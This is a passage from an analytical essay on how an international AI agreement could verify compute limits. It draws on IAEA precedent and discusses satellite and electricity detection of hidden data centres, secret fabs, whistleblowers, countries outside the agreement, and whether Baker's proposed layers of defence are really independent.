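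Under the old rules, IAEA inspectors had few ways to look for a secret site. They could in theory demand a "special inspection" anywhere, but governments thought this appropriate only if the IAEA already had credible evidence of a violation, which was difficult to get without an inspection. The IAEA could also ask a state for an explanation. It began using satellite images only in the 1990s.

After Iraq, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, which states sign separately. The protocol makes it much easier politically for inspectors to visit undeclared places. States must also report more activities, including uranium mining, and the notice for some visits to declared sites falls from 24 hours to two, or less in exceptional cases.

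Inspectors still need to know where to go. Baker counts four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities: Iraq, Syria, North Korea and Iran. The agency found none of these facilities mainly through its own routine procedures, and in the last three countries it learned of them mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. Almost all of these cases involved states without the Additional Protocol in force. The newer system, which includes the Protocol, might do better, but experts still expect intelligence to play a central role.

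An AI agreement would need a similar right to inspect suspected sites, called a challenge inspection. The notice would have to be short because a few dozen lorries could probably remove a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, housed in 1,250 eight-chip servers, in a day or two. The power lines and cooling equipment would remain, but inspectors could not prove how many chips had been there. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate, such as keeping inspectors out, as a violation in itself.

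### Searching for undeclared data centres

Large data centres are hard to hide because of their power and cooling. Whether size gives a secret cluster away depends on how many chips a violation takes. The table compares this with the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which bans training above 10²⁴ operations:

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach the ban | Approximate power | What is visible from above |
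|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 100 MW or more | Substation, power lines, very large cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside an unusually small building |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 117 days | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

*Times from Scher and colleagues; other details mainly from Koopmanschap and Barten.*

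Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most data centres of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide them. They rely on a single study, in which an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample. The four it missed all used 3.2 megawatts or less. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that an owner could hide even a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they say this would be difficult.

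Satellites would therefore be quite useful for an agreement that tries to detect hundreds of thousands of chips, but almost no help in enforcing the draft treaty against a 1,000-chip cluster, which could look like a hospital from above and break the ban in 12 days.

Locating a data centre also doesn't show whether it contains AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' power use. Inspectors might have to visit many ordinary data centres, including some that run classified government networks.

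#### Electricity records

Data centres use power steadily, so electricity bills can reveal one disguised as something else. But aluminium smelters, desalination plants and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States alone, some as large as 500 megawatts. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has secretly converted one into a data centre, which seems feasible for sites that large. Visiting every site that uses about 0.1 megawatts would not work, because millions of businesses use that much.

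Inspectors would also need the utility's cooperation. A government that owned the utility could falsify its bills, though it could not easily hide the power lines. Scher and colleagues note that burying them takes a long time and that satellites could detect the digging.

#### Underground and underwater sites

A government could hide a cluster underground, inside a working factory or in sealed capsules on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examined the seabed option and found that power and cooling would be manageable even for 100,000 H100s. An underwater cluster would probably not warm the surface enough for satellites to detect it, except in shallow, calm water.

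Maintenance is the main obstacle. Meta trained one of its models on 16,384 H100s for 54 days and had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging a part or cleaning a cable, which they can't do inside a sealed capsule. A government could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but that would be very expensive and take a lot of time.

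A cluster at sea would be easier to spot during construction than once it was finished. Teague and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and these ships normally broadcast their positions. They consider underground sites and disguised factories more likely hiding places.

#### Secret fabs

A secret fab would need machines and a steady supply of wafers and chemicals. Baker proposes monitoring suppliers' sales for purchases that no declared fab made, using satellite images to look for construction, and inspecting suspected sites. The accounts of chip-making machines would help with monitoring sales, except for machines built and sold within one country.

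Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently make frontier AI chips in a secret fab, because such a fab would be too large and complex to keep secret. If less advanced chips became enough to violate an agreement, smaller fabs would become useful, but they would still be easier to find than the data centres using their chips. A more realistic danger is a known fab whose operator falsely claims that it makes only phone chips.

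#### People who know

A small cluster may be invisible from outside, but somebody has to build and run it. Scher and colleagues list researchers, data-centre operators, cooling technicians and hardware sellers among the people who could reveal a secret site. If each of *n* people has a chance *q* of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently, then:

**Chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ**

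If each person's chance is 0.5 per cent, the overall chance is 92 per cent with 500 people and 22 per cent with 50. A government could also lower *q* by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families. If *q* fell to 0.1 per cent, the overall chance with 500 people would be 39 per cent.

These numbers are invented, but they show why whistleblowers are more useful against big projects. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but consider their effectiveness unclear for the same reason. Interviews could help by exposing contradictions, for example if a technician says he spent a year repairing servers at a site with no declared servers.

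### Countries outside the agreement

A country that never joined would have no duty to declare its chips or admit inspectors. If the parties made nearly all the world's chips, their accounts would still help set an upper limit on that country's stock. It could not have more than the chips it held when the agreement began, plus legal imports, smuggled chips and its own production.

Smuggling would probably be the largest uncertainty. In the invented ledger above, 0.4 per cent of the chips were missing. If the same share of 45 million chips went missing and all of them reached one country outside the agreement, that country would gain 180,000 chips. Even Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the number of chips already smuggled to China is higher than this.

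The draft treaty deals with countries outside the agreement mainly by restricting sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to them. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three include export controls on AI chips and two include controls on chip-making equipment. Only the draft treaty would also restrict outsiders' access to chips they rent over the internet. Without that restriction, a country that couldn't buy chips could rent them from a data centre inside the agreement. Renting is less dangerous than a sale, though, because inspectors could monitor the data centre.

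Trade restrictions hurt countries that depend on imports but have much less effect on a country with its own chip industry. Scher and colleagues therefore want both the United States and China in the agreement from the start. They expect that if only these two countries stopped, the next most advanced developer would catch up within a couple of years. Other countries could gain access to AI infrastructure by joining and might face sanctions if they refused. The draft agreement permits "protective actions", including limited military strikes, as a last resort against a country developing superintelligence.

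Parties could also cheat through countries outside the agreement. A government might ship chips to a friendly country before the agreement began and use them remotely. Each party should therefore have to declare the chips that its government and companies own or rent abroad, even though inspectors may be unable to visit them.

A party might also join, build up its stock and leave. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the country would have to hand over its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. These terms go beyond any that Scher and colleagues found in earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires only 90 days' notice. A government that left in order to race ahead would probably refuse to hand anything over. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept developing nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The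 remaining parties would at least know from the accounts roughly how many chips the departing country had and where they had last been.

### Are there really five layers of defence?

Baker claims that a verification system built from these methods would have at least five layers of defence against chips at undeclared locations. At least two would detect each way of getting chips there, at least two more would detect each way of keeping them there, and the fifth would be human sources.

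If five layers failed independently and each had a 70 per cent chance of detecting a violation, all five would miss it only about 0.2 per cent of the time (0.3⁵).

Old chips weaken this argument. If a party hid them before its first declaration, the layers that monitor fabs, shipments and declared data centres would have nothing to detect. The several layers that Baker rates as highly reliable, with at least a 90 per cent chance of detection, are all in this group.

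The remaining methods, those for finding hidden sites, depend on each other more than they seem to, because inspectors can't make a challenge inspection until they have reason to suspect a site from satellite images, purchase records or an informant.

A state that controlled its whole supply chain would weaken the system further:

| Evidence | Useful for old chips? | If the state controls its supply chain |
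|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' instruments and gate checks at fabs | No | Still useful, if nobody tampers with them |
| Records of wafer, memory and equipment suppliers | Partly, for reconstructing past output | Can all be false |
| Inspections and cameras at declared data centres | No | Still useful for declared chips |
| Satellites and foreign intelligence | Yes, for large sites | Still useful |
| Purchases of servers, cooling and power equipment | Only if the site is new | Can all be false |
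| Challenge inspections | Yes, with a lead | Fewer leads, and possible delays |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Yes | Weaker, since the state can threaten everyone |

*Assessment based on the methods in Baker's scheme.*

Records from several suppliers provide little more assurance than records from one if all the suppliers answer to the same government. Whistleblowing and interviews could also fail together, because the same threats would silence both whistleblowers and interviewees.

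Inspectors would rely mainly on foreign intelligence and human sources to find old chips in such a state. If each had a 70 per cent chance of success and the two were independent, both would fail 9 per cent of the time. Intelligence agencies also use human sources, so the two are probably not fully independent and the chance of both failing would be higher.

Baker and colleagues later proposed six "largely independent" layers for checking the location and use of chips. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between them, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The technical layers could do little to detect an undeclared old cluster, because inspectors could not install the devices there and older chips may lack the security features.

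No country currently controls a supply chain that could make AI chips on Nvidia's scale. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 per cent as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. As long as Huawei needs foreign memory, suppliers outside China will have some records that inspectors can compare with Huawei's declarations, although those records won't include smuggled memory. If Chinese companies learn to make enough memory, inspectors will no longer have those records to compare and will depend much more on their own instruments inside Chinese fabs and packaging plants.
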